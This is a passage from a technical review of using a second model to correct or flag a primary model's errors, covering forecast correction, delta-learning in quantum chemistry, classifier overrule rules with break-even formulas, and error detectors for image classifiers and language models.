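| 48 | 3.44 | 3.21 | 2.99 |

ORCA cut the error by 45% at one hour but by only 13% at 48 hours, because a measurement is less useful for predicting the wind two days later. The linear regression achieved about three-quarters of ORCA's improvement at one hour and half of it at 48 hours. Developers of a corrector should therefore try a simple regression first and judge a neural network by how much it improves on the regression.

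The gains were largest at coastal stations and smallest for drifting buoys. A fixed station has the same surroundings in training and in use, so the corrector can learn the errors the first model makes there, whereas a buoy drifts into waters with few past measurements.

For the strongest 5% of observed winds, ORCA's advantage disappeared at about 18 hours, and at 36 to 48 hours its forecasts were 5% to 7% worse than the uncorrected ones. Peduto and colleagues suggest that this happened because such winds were rare in the training data and intense weather changes quickly. Selecting cases by the observed wind may also exaggerate the problem, because a corrector trained to minimise its average error gives moderate forecasts when the evidence is weak, and these are too low when the wind turns out to be extreme. Still, sailors need accurate forecasts most in strong winds, and the average improvement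 does not show this loss.

Neural networks have also improved temperature forecasts. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) compares a neural correction of Japanese forecasts with an older method based on Kalman filters, which update an estimate of the error as new observations arrive. The Kalman filters reduced the models' bias but left the forecasts too warm on average. The neural network brought the mean error to within 0.05 °C of zero and also reduced the root mean squared error.

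### Correcting a model while it runs

The weather correctors described so far adjust a finished forecast. A second model can also correct the simulation at each step, so that an early error has less chance to grow. If I(x) is the physical model's next state of the atmosphere, the corrected state is

I(x) + F(x),

where F is a neural network. The next step starts from this corrected state, so every correction influences all later ones.

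*Batched NN 4D-Var* (Farchi, Chrust and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Every 12 hours, the centre's system adjusts its latest short forecast to fit new observations, and the size of this adjustment indicates how far the forecast had drifted. The researchers used these adjustments in place of the residual, because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. They trained a network on adjustments from April 2017 to March 2021 and divided its output into small corrections for the individual steps.

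On forecasts for 2025, the correction reduced errors by up to about 4% and added less than 3% to the computation. The benefit peaked after one or two days and then faded. In a similar earlier set-up, the network had predicted about a quarter of the variance in the temperature adjustments, so most of its apparent skill didn't carry over to the running model. One reason is that dividing an adjustment equally among the steps assumes errors grow at a constant rate, which they don't.

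Farchi and colleagues then continued the training inside the running model, adjusting the network so that the corrected simulation matched observations from 2024. When they processed the year in chronological order, in 48-hour periods, forecasts made during training had some errors reduced by more than 10%. But each of these forecasts used a network already fitted to observations from after the forecast's starting time. When they applied the networks to 2025, forecasts got steadily worse the longer the networks had been trained.

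Training in chronological order was part of the problem, because a weather model's errors change with the seasons. A network that trains on one period after another can adapt to the latest errors at the expense of more general ones. Farchi and colleagues therefore drew periods from 2024 at random, calculated an update to the network for each, and applied the average. Networks trained this way consistently improved the forecasts for 2025, but the researchers had to switch the correction off between 30° south and 30° north, half of the Earth's surface, because it made forecasts there worse.

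Climate simulations run for years, so a small correction has much longer to destabilise them. *Retrofitting Earth System Models with Cadence-Limited Neural Operator Updates* (2025) describes networks that correct the simulated atmosphere in E3SM, a US climate model. The networks apply weak corrections at intervals instead of continuously. A corrected simulation of 2012 to 2016 remained stable and was measurably better than an uncorrected one.

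### Chemistry

Chemists can calculate a molecule's energy with methods that range from fast and rough to slow and accurate. Instead of running the slow method on every molecule, they can run both methods on a small sample and train a model to predict the difference:

Δ = E_accurate − E_cheap.

In chemistry, a second model can learn the difference between the results of a fast method and a more accurate one. For a new molecule, chemists run only the fast method and add the predicted difference. *Big Data meets Quantum Chemistry Approximations* (2015) introduced this approach as Δ-machine learning. On more than 100,000 organic molecules, a fast method called PM7 had an average error of 7.2 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Training the second model on less than 1% of the molecules reduced the error to about 5, and training it on less than 10% reduced the error to about 3. Chemists usually aim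 for an error of 1 kcal/mol, known as chemical accuracy.

The method works best when the faster, less accurate calculation already accounts for most of the differences between molecules. *Machine Learning, Quantum Mechanics, and Chemical Compound Space* (2015) states this as an assumption that the faster and more accurate methods rank molecules in nearly the same order. If they do, the difference between their results tends to vary smoothly, and a model can learn it from few examples.

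*Molecular Similarity in Machine Learning of Energies in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2025) shows how much the accuracy of a corrected prediction depends on which faster method is corrected. A model that directly learned the energy from CCSD(T), a slow method that chemists often use as a reference, had an average error of 0.04 hartree, or about 25 kcal/mol. Correcting the Hartree–Fock method reduced the error to 0.016 hartree, and correcting density functional theory, which was closer to the CCSD(T) energy from the start, reduced it to 0.007. Correcting Hartree–Fock gave the larger error even though CCSD(T) builds on a Hartree–Fock calculation. Even the best result, about 4.4 kcal/mol, was well short of chemical accuracy.

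*OrbitAll* (2025) reports that a model using this approach reached chemical accuracy with about a tenth of the training data that the next best model needed. The next best model learned the energies directly, but it also lacked OrbitAll's information about electron orbitals, so the smaller data requirement can't be attributed to the correction alone.

*Fine-tuning foundation models of materials interatomic potentials with frozen transfer learning* (2025) compared correction with two alternatives for predicting the behaviour of copper and hydrogen. The primary model was MACE-MP, a neural network pretrained on many materials. Training a second network to correct MACE-MP's errors worked less well than training a new network from scratch, except on the smallest training sets, where the corrected predictions were still too inaccurate for practical use. Retraining part of MACE-MP gave the best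 results. A likely explanation is that a neural network's errors on an unfamiliar material can be as irregular as the energies themselves, so learning the errors is no easier than learning the energies. Physical methods that need little computation tend to make more regular errors.

Correction also adds computing time. *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?* (2026) points out that the fast, approximate calculation has to run for every new prediction, while a model that learns the accurate result directly doesn't need it. The added time is minor for one molecule but adds up in a simulation that needs millions of energy predictions.

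A model that only predicts the size of the error can do so without even the quick calculation. *Δ-ML Ensembles for Selecting Quantum Chemistry Methods to Compute Intermolecular Interactions* (2025) describes networks that estimate how inaccurate a method would be for a given system before anyone runs it. Chemists can use these predictions, along with estimates of computing time, to help choose a method that is accurate enough without being needlessly slow.

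### How far a correction can go

A corrector can bring predictions closer only to the reference values in its training data. In the gravitational-wave study by Fragkouli and colleagues, the primary networks imitate a slow physical model called SEOBNRv4. The researchers compared complete waves using the mismatch, which is 0 when two waves have the same shape. On 30,000 waves held out of training, the correction roughly halved the median mismatch and reduced the largest from 0.0077 to 0.00058, a factor of 13.

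Like RIO, the second networks learned from residuals on the primary networks' own training data. This did little harm here because, with 200,000 training waves, the primary networks' errors were almost the same on training examples as on new ones.

One limit on the correction is that the primary networks output 26 numbers, from which a fixed formula rebuilds the full wave. Even if those numbers were perfectly accurate, the largest mismatch would be 0.0005, so the correction had already removed nearly all of the worst-case error it could. The second limit is the accuracy of SEOBNRv4, whose own error is between 0.0001 and 0.01. For many waves, the corrected networks are now closer to SEOBNRv4 than SEOBNRv4 is to the waves it describes, so correcting them further toward it would improve physical accuracy little.

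## How does a second model overrule a wrong classification?

A correction to a number can help even if it is only partly right, but a class label can only stay or change, and every mistaken change replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Correctors for classifiers therefore usually separate the error detector from the repair rule.

Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues describe this design in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018), for systems that are too costly to retrain. The detector can use the system's inputs, outputs and internal signals. Developers can build it in much the same way for any task, but the repair rule depends on the task. A good corrector, in their view, is simple, learns in a single calculation, leaves correct behaviour intact and doesn't undo earlier fixes. To correct further mistakes, developers can treat the system and its first corrector as one system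 and add a second corrector to it. But Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin warn in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) that if a system makes too many mistakes, its correctors can conflict and the system needs retraining.

### A linear error detector

One of the simplest detectors is Fisher's linear discriminant. It multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and flags the case if the total reaches a threshold. One formula gives all the weights:

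w = (C₁ + C₀)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀).

Here m₁ is the average of the signals over the known errors, and m₀ is their average over correct outputs. The covariance matrices C₁ and C₀ measure how much each signal varies and how the signals vary together within each group.

Suppose a detector uses two signals that average 3 and 1 among errors and both average 0 among correct outputs. The variances of the two groups add up to 4 for the first signal and 1 for the second, and the covariances between the signals sum to zero. Dividing each difference in averages by the summed variance gives weights of 3/4 = 0.75 and 1/1 = 1. The second signal gets the larger weight, although its averages differ less, because it varies less within the groups. If the three known errors have signals (3, 1), (2, 1.5) and (4, 0.5), their weighted totals are 3.25, 3 and 3.5, so flagging totals of 3 or more catches all of them. A correct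 output at (2, 0.5) has a total of 2 and passes, but one at (4, 0.2) has a total of 3.2, so the detector wrongly flags it.

In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) used this method to remove false alarms from a neural network that finds pedestrians in images. They used the 4,096 values in the network's second-to-last layer as signals. Many of these values carry nearly the same information, so the covariance matrix can't be inverted reliably. To fix this, the researchers first condensed the values into between 50 and 2,000 combinations called principal components.

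A simpler detector that ignored the covariances removed a chosen false alarm, but on average it also removed 2.1% of 114,000 correct detections, or about 2,400. Fisher's discriminant, which accounts for the covariances, removed a single false alarm without losing any correct detections. It needed more than 87 principal components to remove 25 false alarms at once without losses.

These results come from the same data that the researchers used to build the detectors. The detector for 25 false alarms was also bound to catch all of them, because its threshold was the lowest total among them. The researchers then built detectors from false alarms in a new street video, which contained 2,896 correct detections and 189 false alarms. One discriminant could remove more than ten false alarms at no cost, but when it had to remove more, it also removed a growing number of real pedestrians. (Gorban and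 colleagues also prove theorems about when a linear boundary can separate errors from correct cases.)

The repair rule in this system is trivial because there are only two possible answers. It makes the detection score negative, which changes "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". Because the corrector examines only positive detections, it can remove false alarms but can't find a pedestrian that the network missed.

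### Adjusting the classifier's confidence

A detector can also start from softmax confidence and learn where that confidence is misleading. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) does this with RED, which adapts RIO from numeric prediction to classification. Each past case gets a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the residual is the target minus the softmax confidence. If the classifier is 90% confident, the residual is +0.1 when it is right and −0.9 when it is wrong.

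A Gaussian process then learns to predict this residual from the input and the full list of class probabilities. For a new case, RED adds the predicted residual to the classifier's confidence. A case with a confidence of 0.9 and a predicted residual of −0.3 scores 0.6, while a case with a confidence of 0.7 and a predicted residual of 0 stays at 0.7. The first case now ranks as more suspect, although the classifier was more confident about it. Ordinary recalibration generally doesn't change the ranking of cases, so it doesn't make errors easier to pick out.

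Like RIO, RED predicts a residual close to zero for unfamiliar inputs, so it relies mostly on the softmax confidence. The variance of the predicted residual is high for these inputs, which can serve as a separate warning.

Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with other detectors on 125 datasets, mainly by average precision, which averages a detector's precision over different thresholds. RED was significantly better than softmax confidence on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. Trust Score, which compares the classifier's answer with the labels of nearby examples, came closest to RED on some datasets. RED did better than Trust Score on 53 datasets and worse on 16. The improvement was smaller for large image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, average precision rose from 47.1% to 49.9% for one network.

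RED needs examples of errors to learn from. If a classifier makes no mistakes on its training and validation data, every target is 1, and the developers have to set aside other data on which it makes some errors. RED detects errors but doesn't change any labels, so it doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

### When overruling pays

Suppose a corrector overrules n outputs, of which a share p were wrong. The replacement is right in a share r of those wrong cases. Overruling then gains npr correct answers. It loses n(1 − p) correct answers, because every output that was right becomes wrong. The remaining cases go from one wrong label to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The net gain is

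n[pr − (1 − p)],

which is positive only if

p > 1/(1 + r).

With two classes, changing a wrong label always gives the right one, so r = 1 and more than half of the overruled outputs must have been wrong. If the replacement is right only half the time, r = 0.5 and more than two-thirds must have been wrong. The table shows the break-even point for several values of r, and the net change per 100 overruled outputs when 60 of them were wrong:

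| Replacement right in | Break-even share of wrong outputs | Net change in correct answers when 60% were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| all wrong cases | 50% | +20 |
| three-quarters | 57% | +5 |
| half | 67% | −10 |
| a quarter | 80% | −25 |
| one in nine | 90% | −33 |

The last row corresponds to guessing at random among the nine other labels in a ten-class problem. A detector that is right 60% of the time is useful for flagging cases for a doctor, but using it to overrule the classifier can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the repair rule.

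The condition applies to all overruled outputs taken together, so it can hold even when overruling does harm for some kinds of case. A stricter threshold might then improve accuracy more. For a single kind of case, the original label is right with probability 1 − p and the replacement is right with probability pr, so the corrector should overrule only if pr is greater than 1 − p.

The calculation assumes that overruling always changes the label. A repair rule that checks the answer again could confirm a label that the detector flagged by mistake. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, allow for this. Their formula for the reduction in the error rate is

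e₀ r_d r_p − (1 − e₀) φρ.

The first term multiplies the original error rate e₀ by the share of errors that the detector flags (r_d) and the share of flagged errors that the repair corrects (r_p). The second term multiplies the share of answers that were right by the share of those that the detector flags (φ) and the share of flagged right answers that the repair spoils (ρ). For the flagged outputs alone, the break-even condition is p > ρ/(ρ + r). When the repair spoils every flagged right answer, ρ is 1 and the condition is the same as before.

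Polat and colleagues had language models state the formulas of molecules and compared the answers with a database. If the two disagreed, the model received the database value and answered again. In a separate test on saved answers, only 51% of the detector's flags were real errors, barely above the lowest rate at which always changing a flagged answer could break even. But a model that already had the right formula usually kept it. Across 444 question-model pairs, the procedure corrected 86 answers and spoiled 6. The error rate among the formulas the models stated fell from 22% to 4%.

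### Why the second choice is often no better

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, explain why replacing a classifier's doubtful first choice with its second choice often fails. They study correctors made of logical rules. A detection rule marks a label as an error when a certain condition holds, and a correction rule replaces it with another label. If a model labels the same car both "Toyota" and "US-made brand", for example, the contradiction shows that at least one label is wrong but doesn't identify the car.

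Suppose the model labels 100 cars "Toyota" and 80 of them are Toyotas. It also gives 20 of the 100 the contradictory label, and of these 20 cars, 9 are Toyotas, 6 are Dodges and 5 are Fords. The detector works, because 55% of the flagged labels are wrong, compared with 20% of all 100. Withdrawing the "Toyota" label from the 20 cars raises the label's precision from 80% to 89% (71 out of 80). But relabelling them all as Dodges would leave only 6 of them correct instead of 9. In the break-even rule, p is 55% and r is 6/11, so overruling would increase the number of correct labels only if more than about 65% of the flagged labels were wrong.

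Withdrawing labels also lowers recall, because the 9 real Toyotas among the flagged cars lose their correct label. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) presents an algorithm that looks for the conditions that raise precision most while keeping the loss of recall below a chosen limit. A correction rule can then recover some of the lost recall, but Shakarian and colleagues report that it was less effective at this in an application with five classes.

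They also prove that if relabelled cases are right less often than the existing labels of the class they move to, that class's precision falls. This can happen even when relabelling improves overall accuracy. If 12 of the 20 flagged cars were Dodges and 4 were Toyotas, changing all 20 labels from "Toyota" to "Dodge" would add a net 8 correct answers. But if the model already had 100 "Dodge" labels and 80 were right, the precision of "Dodge" would fall from 80% to 77% (92 out of 120).

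A well-trained classifier has already chosen the most probable class, so a corrector usually needs new information to choose a better one. Correction is also easier if some errors matter much more than others, because the corrector then only has to avoid the serious ones. For example, it may be enough to know that a skin lesion is benign without knowing its exact type.

### Targeting the most serious errors

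Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, built a corrector on this idea. They sort the classes into two groups, such as benign and malignant, and try to correct only errors that put an input in the wrong group. The paper calls these errors "non-human" because people rarely confuse a cat with a dog, although it acknowledges that people can make some of the medical errors.

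A neural network called ResNet-50 first classifies the image by giving each class a probability. An error detector made of boosted decision trees then uses these probabilities to predict whether the answer is wrong. If it flags the answer, a second set of trees, trained only on errors, predicts whether the correct class is in the same group as the answer or in the other group. If it predicts the other group, the repair rule switches to the most probable class in that group. If it predicts the same group, the original answer stands, even though the detector flagged it.

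For example, suppose the classifier gives a skin lesion a 40% chance of being melanoma, 5% of being basal cell carcinoma (another cancer), 35% of being an ordinary mole and 20% of being benign keratosis (a harmless growth). Its first answer is melanoma. If both later stages indicate a cross-group error, the system changes the answer to an ordinary mole. The classifier's own probabilities already favour benign, 55% to 45%. Adding up the probabilities in each group would give the same result without a second model, so it would be a useful baseline for this kind of corrector.

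Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested the system on photographs of pets, skin lesions and patches of prostate tissue. The table includes the detector's Matthews correlation with the actual errors, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for no relation:

| | Pets | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 37 | 7 | 4 |
| Test images | 18,500 | 1,512 | 2,122 |
| Accuracy before | 76.9% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
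| Accuracy after | 77.6% | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Cross-group errors before | 1,843 | 220 | 191 |
| Cross-group errors after | 1,702 | 145 | 167 |
| Detector's precision | 62% | 67% | 49% |
| Detector's correlation with errors | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The correction took 0.1 milliseconds per image and added less than 2% to the computing time.

On prostate tissue, the detector alone was nearly useless. It judged 68.28% of the classifier's answers correctly, slightly less than the 68.43% it would have achieved by never flagging an answer. Its reported scores imply that it flagged about 130 patches, about half of which were errors. By the break-even rule, overruling all of them would have lowered accuracy. The third stage made the flags useful by selecting which flagged answers to change. On actual errors, its predictions of the error type had a correlation of 0.84 with the true type.

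Detection was probably weak partly because the detector learned from the probabilities the classifier gave to its own training images, rather than from out-of-fold predictions.

The paper reports that the trained detector was more precise than softmax confidence on all three datasets, with 67% precision compared with 45% on skin lesions. However, the softmax baseline flagged every answer with below-average confidence, so it flagged far more answers than the detector did. According to the reported scores, the baseline caught about 72% of the errors and the detector about 39%. A lower confidence threshold would flag fewer answers and might well raise the baseline's precision, so a fair comparison would measure both at the same recall.

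### Which errors the correction removed

The total number of cross-group errors combines two mistakes with very different consequences. Calling a benign lesion malignant can lead to worry and an unnecessary biopsy, while calling a malignant lesion benign can delay the treatment of a cancer. The detailed results for the two medical datasets separate them:

| Error | Skin, before | Skin, after | Prostate, before | Prostate, after |
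|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign called malignant | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant called benign | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |
| Wrong type of benign lesion | 64 | 78 | – | – |
| Wrong type or grade of cancer | 30 | 27 | 479 | 487 |
| All errors | 314 | 250 | 670 | 654 |

On skin lesions, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 153 to 75. Missed malignancies rose from 67 to 70, which could be chance. The 64 additional correct answers, which the paper describes as 64 more patients correctly diagnosed, were all for benign lesions. The number of malignant lesions diagnosed correctly did not change.

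The table also contradicts part of the paper's explanation. Errors within a group rose from 94 to 105, which Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates interpret as a sign that the system had turned serious errors, such as missed cancers, into milder ones. On skin lesions, the increase was entirely among benign lesions. Some that had been false alarms were now labeled as the wrong benign type, while errors about the type of cancer fell by three.

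Their explanation fits the prostate tissue results much better. Missed cancers fell from 136 patches to 115. In net terms, 13 of these 21 patches received the correct cancer grade and 8 received the wrong one. The correction therefore reduced the more dangerous kind of error only on the dataset with the far weaker detector.

The results for the pet photographs were also one-sided. The number of cats mistaken for dogs fell from 848 to 705, while the number of dogs mistaken for cats rose from 995 to 997.

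The skin-lesion corrector removed 78 false alarms but added three missed cancers. This makes diagnosis safer only if a missed cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm.

A corrector can be designed to account for the harm each kind of error causes. Suppose a missed cancer is k times as bad as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that the original label is wrong. Changing "malignant" to "benign" saves one unit of harm if the original label was wrong and causes k units if it was right, so the change reduces expected harm only when p > k/(1 + k). For the opposite change, the condition is p > 1/(1 + k). With k = 10, the corrector should be at least 91% sure that a malignant label is wrong before changing it to benign, but only 9% sure that a benign label is wrong before changing it to malignant. The three-stage system does not build in this asymmetry, and Mohammadi-Seif and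 Baeza-Yates list cost-sensitive learning as future work.

### Comparison with retraining

The seven-class skin classifier was trained to name the type of lesion, not to decide whether it is benign or malignant. It put 85.4% of the lesions in the right group, and correction raised this to 90.4%. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also trained a ResNet-50 directly on the two groups, and it reached 89.4%. Direct training would thus have achieved about four of the five percentage points that the corrector gained. The remaining difference is about 15 of 1,512 images, which could be chance. But the corrected system also names the type of lesion.

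Retraining had a much larger advantage in an experiment on facial expressions. Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025), in *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples*, trained a network on six of seven emotions, so that it got every face with the seventh wrong. They then trained a corrector, again made of boosted trees, to recognize the missing emotion from the network's internal signals. For this they used images that the network had not seen in training. They repeated the experiment for each emotion and compared the results with a network trained on all seven. For three of the emotions, the share of faces recognized was:

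| Missing emotion | Six-emotion network with corrector | Network trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 77% | 90% |
| Sadness | 24% | 78% |
| Anger | 20% | 67% |

The corrector for happiness also made some correct answers about other emotions wrong, including 12% of those for sad faces and 10% for angry ones. Lebedev and colleagues conclude that a corrector takes much less computation than full retraining but is generally less effective.

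## What information lets the second model spot an error?

An error detector needs at least the primary model's input, such as a photograph to classify. Developers can also give it the primary model's answer, the probabilities behind that answer, or the primary model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers used to compute its output. If they control the primary model completely, they can train the two models together.

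A deterministic network computes its activations from its input, so the activations contain no information that the input lacks. A detector that sees only the input could in principle repeat the whole calculation, but in practice it has to learn from a limited number of examples how the primary model treats each kind of input, and activations make this easier. They also add thousands of inputs to the detector, which can make it less accurate when labels are scarce. A signal is therefore worth adding only if it improves on what the developers already have, which for a classifier is usually softmax confidence.

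Navrátil, Arnold and Elder (2021), in *Uncertainty Prediction for Deep Sequential Regression Using Meta Models*, distinguish three settings for models that forecast sequences. In the black-box setting, the second model receives the inputs and the predictions. In the white-box setting, it can also use the internal workings of the finished primary model. In joint training, one network outputs both a prediction ŷ and an estimate ẑ of the size of its error. For a single number, it minimises

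β(y − ŷ)² + (1 − β)(|y − ŷ| − ẑ)².

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises wrong estimates of the error, and β, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The second term can fall because the estimates improve or because the errors become more regular. A forecast that is always exactly ten minutes off has a perfectly predictable error, so with a small β the network's predictions may become less accurate while their errors become easier to predict. Joint training also requires retraining the primary model, which the detectors from 2025 and 2026 described below leave unchanged.

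### The input alone

MetaErr, the detector by Totakura and Chakraborty, uses only the input image. Once trained, it can predict whether the primary model will make an error on an image before that model runs, which saves computation if the primary model requires a lot of it.

Totakura and Chakraborty trained a weak primary model, which classified only 64.08% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so that there were many errors to find. They ranked its 10,000 answers by how likely each was to be right and withheld the lowest-ranked ones. When they kept 70% of the answers, 91.5% of those were correct if ranked by MetaErr and 90.9% if ranked by softmax confidence.

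This small margin means little. The classifier got 6,408 images right, so even a perfect ranking could reach only 6,408 out of 7,000, or 91.54%, at that coverage. The table compares this ceiling with the reported accuracies:

| Coverage | Highest possible | Softmax confidence | MetaErr | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 99.30% | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| 70% | 91.54% | 90.87% | 91.51% | 92.54% |
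| 80% | 80.10% | 78.76% | 80.07% | 81.10% |
| 90% | 71.20% | 70.19% | 71.17% | 72.19% |

From 70% coverage upward, the average of the two scores does better than a perfect ranking, which is impossible. The softmax figures are also inconsistent, because they imply 6,361 correct answers among the 7,000 most trusted images but only 6,301 among the 8,000 most trusted, which include the same 7,000. MetaErr's own figures are possible, but they would require a network given only the image to identify nearly every mistake of another network. A calculation error or a leak of test labels is more likely.

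A second experiment gives more believable evidence that MetaErr detects something. Totakura and Chakraborty trained classifiers on a few labelled images and many that the classifiers labelled themselves, using MetaErr to choose which of these labels to trust. With labels for 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the final classifier reached 47.4% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative, even though MetaErr used up half of the labelled images. With labels for only 1%, the advantage disappeared.

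The prompt can also help predict a language model's errors. The model assigns a probability to each word in the prompt, based on the words before it. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of this probability, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) uses surprisal and related measures to predict when a model will confuse literal and figurative language, for example by taking "Washington" to mean the city instead of the government. The method needs the probabilities of the prompt's words, but not the model's answer or activations.

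On five datasets, these measures detected errors better than simple summaries such as the average likelihood of the prompt. For several larger models, those summaries detected no errors on the hardest datasets. The improvement was clearest for small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, which make more of these mistakes.

### Adding the answer

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, measured how much seeing an answer helps a model predict whether it is correct. They trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict whether other models had answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark correctly. One version received only the question, a second also received the letter of the chosen option, and a third received the full written response. Each addition raised accuracy, with the letter adding 4 percentage points for predictors trained on data from a single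 primary model and 7 points for a predictor trained on data from eight.

The primary model's answer letter helps because Qwen3-8B can answer some of the questions correctly itself. If it works out that the right option is C and the primary model chose B, it can flag the answer without any information about the primary model's habits. The full response adds clues in its wording, since "I believe the answer is 4" may indicate less certainty than "4".

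Xiao and colleagues also removed the primary model's name from the eight-model predictor's input. The predictor's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but its AUROC hardly changed, from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of its skill therefore came from assessing answers in general and did not depend on being told which model wrote them. Because a detector of this kind relies partly on its own assessment of the answer, its value depends on how much it has learned about the subject.

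### What softmax confidence already covers

Combining two detectors that each work well alone can add little if they catch the same errors. Suppose softmax confidence catches 60 of 100 errors and a second detector catches 55. The second detector adds nothing if all 55 are among the 60, but if 30 of them are errors that softmax confidence missed, the two together catch 90.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examines this overlap in image classifiers. One of its networks computes 768 activations just before the final layer, which turns them into class probabilities. Softmax confidence is a single number taken from these probabilities. For any given image, moving the activations slightly in one direction changes this number, while moving them slightly in any of the 767 perpendicular directions leaves it almost unchanged. These other directions might contain evidence of errors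 that softmax confidence misses.

Shin and Kim compared several ways of measuring how unusual an image's activations are. The choice of training images to compare them with mattered most. Using only images of the class the classifier had chosen, instead of the whole training set, raised AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the detector alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence. Shin and Kim call this conditional redundancy, because softmax confidence already reflects how well an image fits its class and the better comparison mostly repeated that information.

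They built a detector, CANARY, to keep only the part of the activations that adds something. It begins with training images that the classifier got right, finds the 512 directions in which their activations vary most, and discards those directions because they mainly separate the classes. For a new image, it measures the distance from the remaining part of the activations to the 100th-nearest training image of the chosen class. It then converts both signals to a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing them with correctly classified validation images. On this scale, s_m is low if the softmax confidence is unusually low, and s_r is low if the distance is unusually large. The final score is

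w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

and a lower score means a more suspect answer.

With w = 0.8, for example, an image with s_m = 0.5 and s_r = 0.01 scores −1.48, while one with s_m = 0.3 and s_r = 0.6 scores −1.07, so the first is more suspect. CANARY doesn't train on errors, but developers need some errors to choose w, which they do using validation images with known labels.

CANARY's gains were largest where softmax confidence was poor at spotting errors. On average across tests with distorted, redrawn and unusually difficult images, CANARY raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4, which had the weaker softmax confidence, and from 0.854 to 0.855 for ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. On ordinary images, CANARY added 0.0008 to the version whose softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.878, and 0.0042 to the version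 where it was 0.865. Architecture can't explain this difference. Developers can therefore check how well softmax confidence spots errors on their own validation data before deciding whether to build a more complicated detector.

Detectors based on activations did worse than softmax confidence when used alone. Trust Score, which came closest to RED in Qiu and Miikkulainen's tests, reached 0.826 for ViT-B/16. Unlike such detectors, CANARY rarely did worse than softmax confidence. By Shin and Kim's main measure, it matched or improved on it in 382 of 385 test conditions, and the three losses were negligible. CANARY can't find an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class in every respect.

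### Hidden states in language models

A language model's hidden states are the activations it computes for each piece of text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses these states to predict whether an answer is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues improved error detection by reading the hidden states at the exact words of the answer, such as the name of a city in a longer reply. However, such probes did not generalise across all skills.

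The signal seems to occupy only a small part of the hidden states. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes worked best on states reduced to between two and eight dimensions. For GPT-2, the probe's score fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. The extra dimensions contained variation unrelated to correctness, and the probe had to learn to ignore it from a limited number of labels.

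A high AUROC doesn't show that hidden states are needed, because the answer and its probabilities may contain the same signal. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore combined five kinds of information that are available without hidden states:

- the answer itself, such as the chosen letter
- its form, such as its length
- its text
- signals from generating it, including word probabilities and agreement among repeated answers
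- the prompt

They trained a classifier on each kind and combined the five scores by stacking. Then they added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states, and measured the improvement.

Li and colleagues used two cybersecurity tasks. In open recall, a model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gave its catalogue number. A number that didn't exist in the catalogue counted as an error. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the AUROCs, with the full written response included in the multiple-choice baseline:

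| Task and model | Five kinds of information | Hidden states alone | All six | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe was much more accurate on recall than on multiple choice, but adding it helped far less on recall. An improved way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised the probe's AUROC on recall to 0.978, but the gain from adding the probe was still only 0.004.

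Hidden states could add little on the recall task. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the catalogue number reached an AUROC of 0.983. The same numbers could appear in the training and test data, so the classifier could partly memorise which ones were real. A developer with access to the catalogue wouldn't need a detector, because looking up the number would reveal every error of this kind.

The multiple-choice results depend on how much of Llama's output the baseline includes. Llama usually explains its choice. When the baseline included only the chosen option, hidden states appeared to add 0.060, compared with 0.039 when it also included the explanation. Studies that compare probes with one simple output signal probably overstate the probes' value in the same way.

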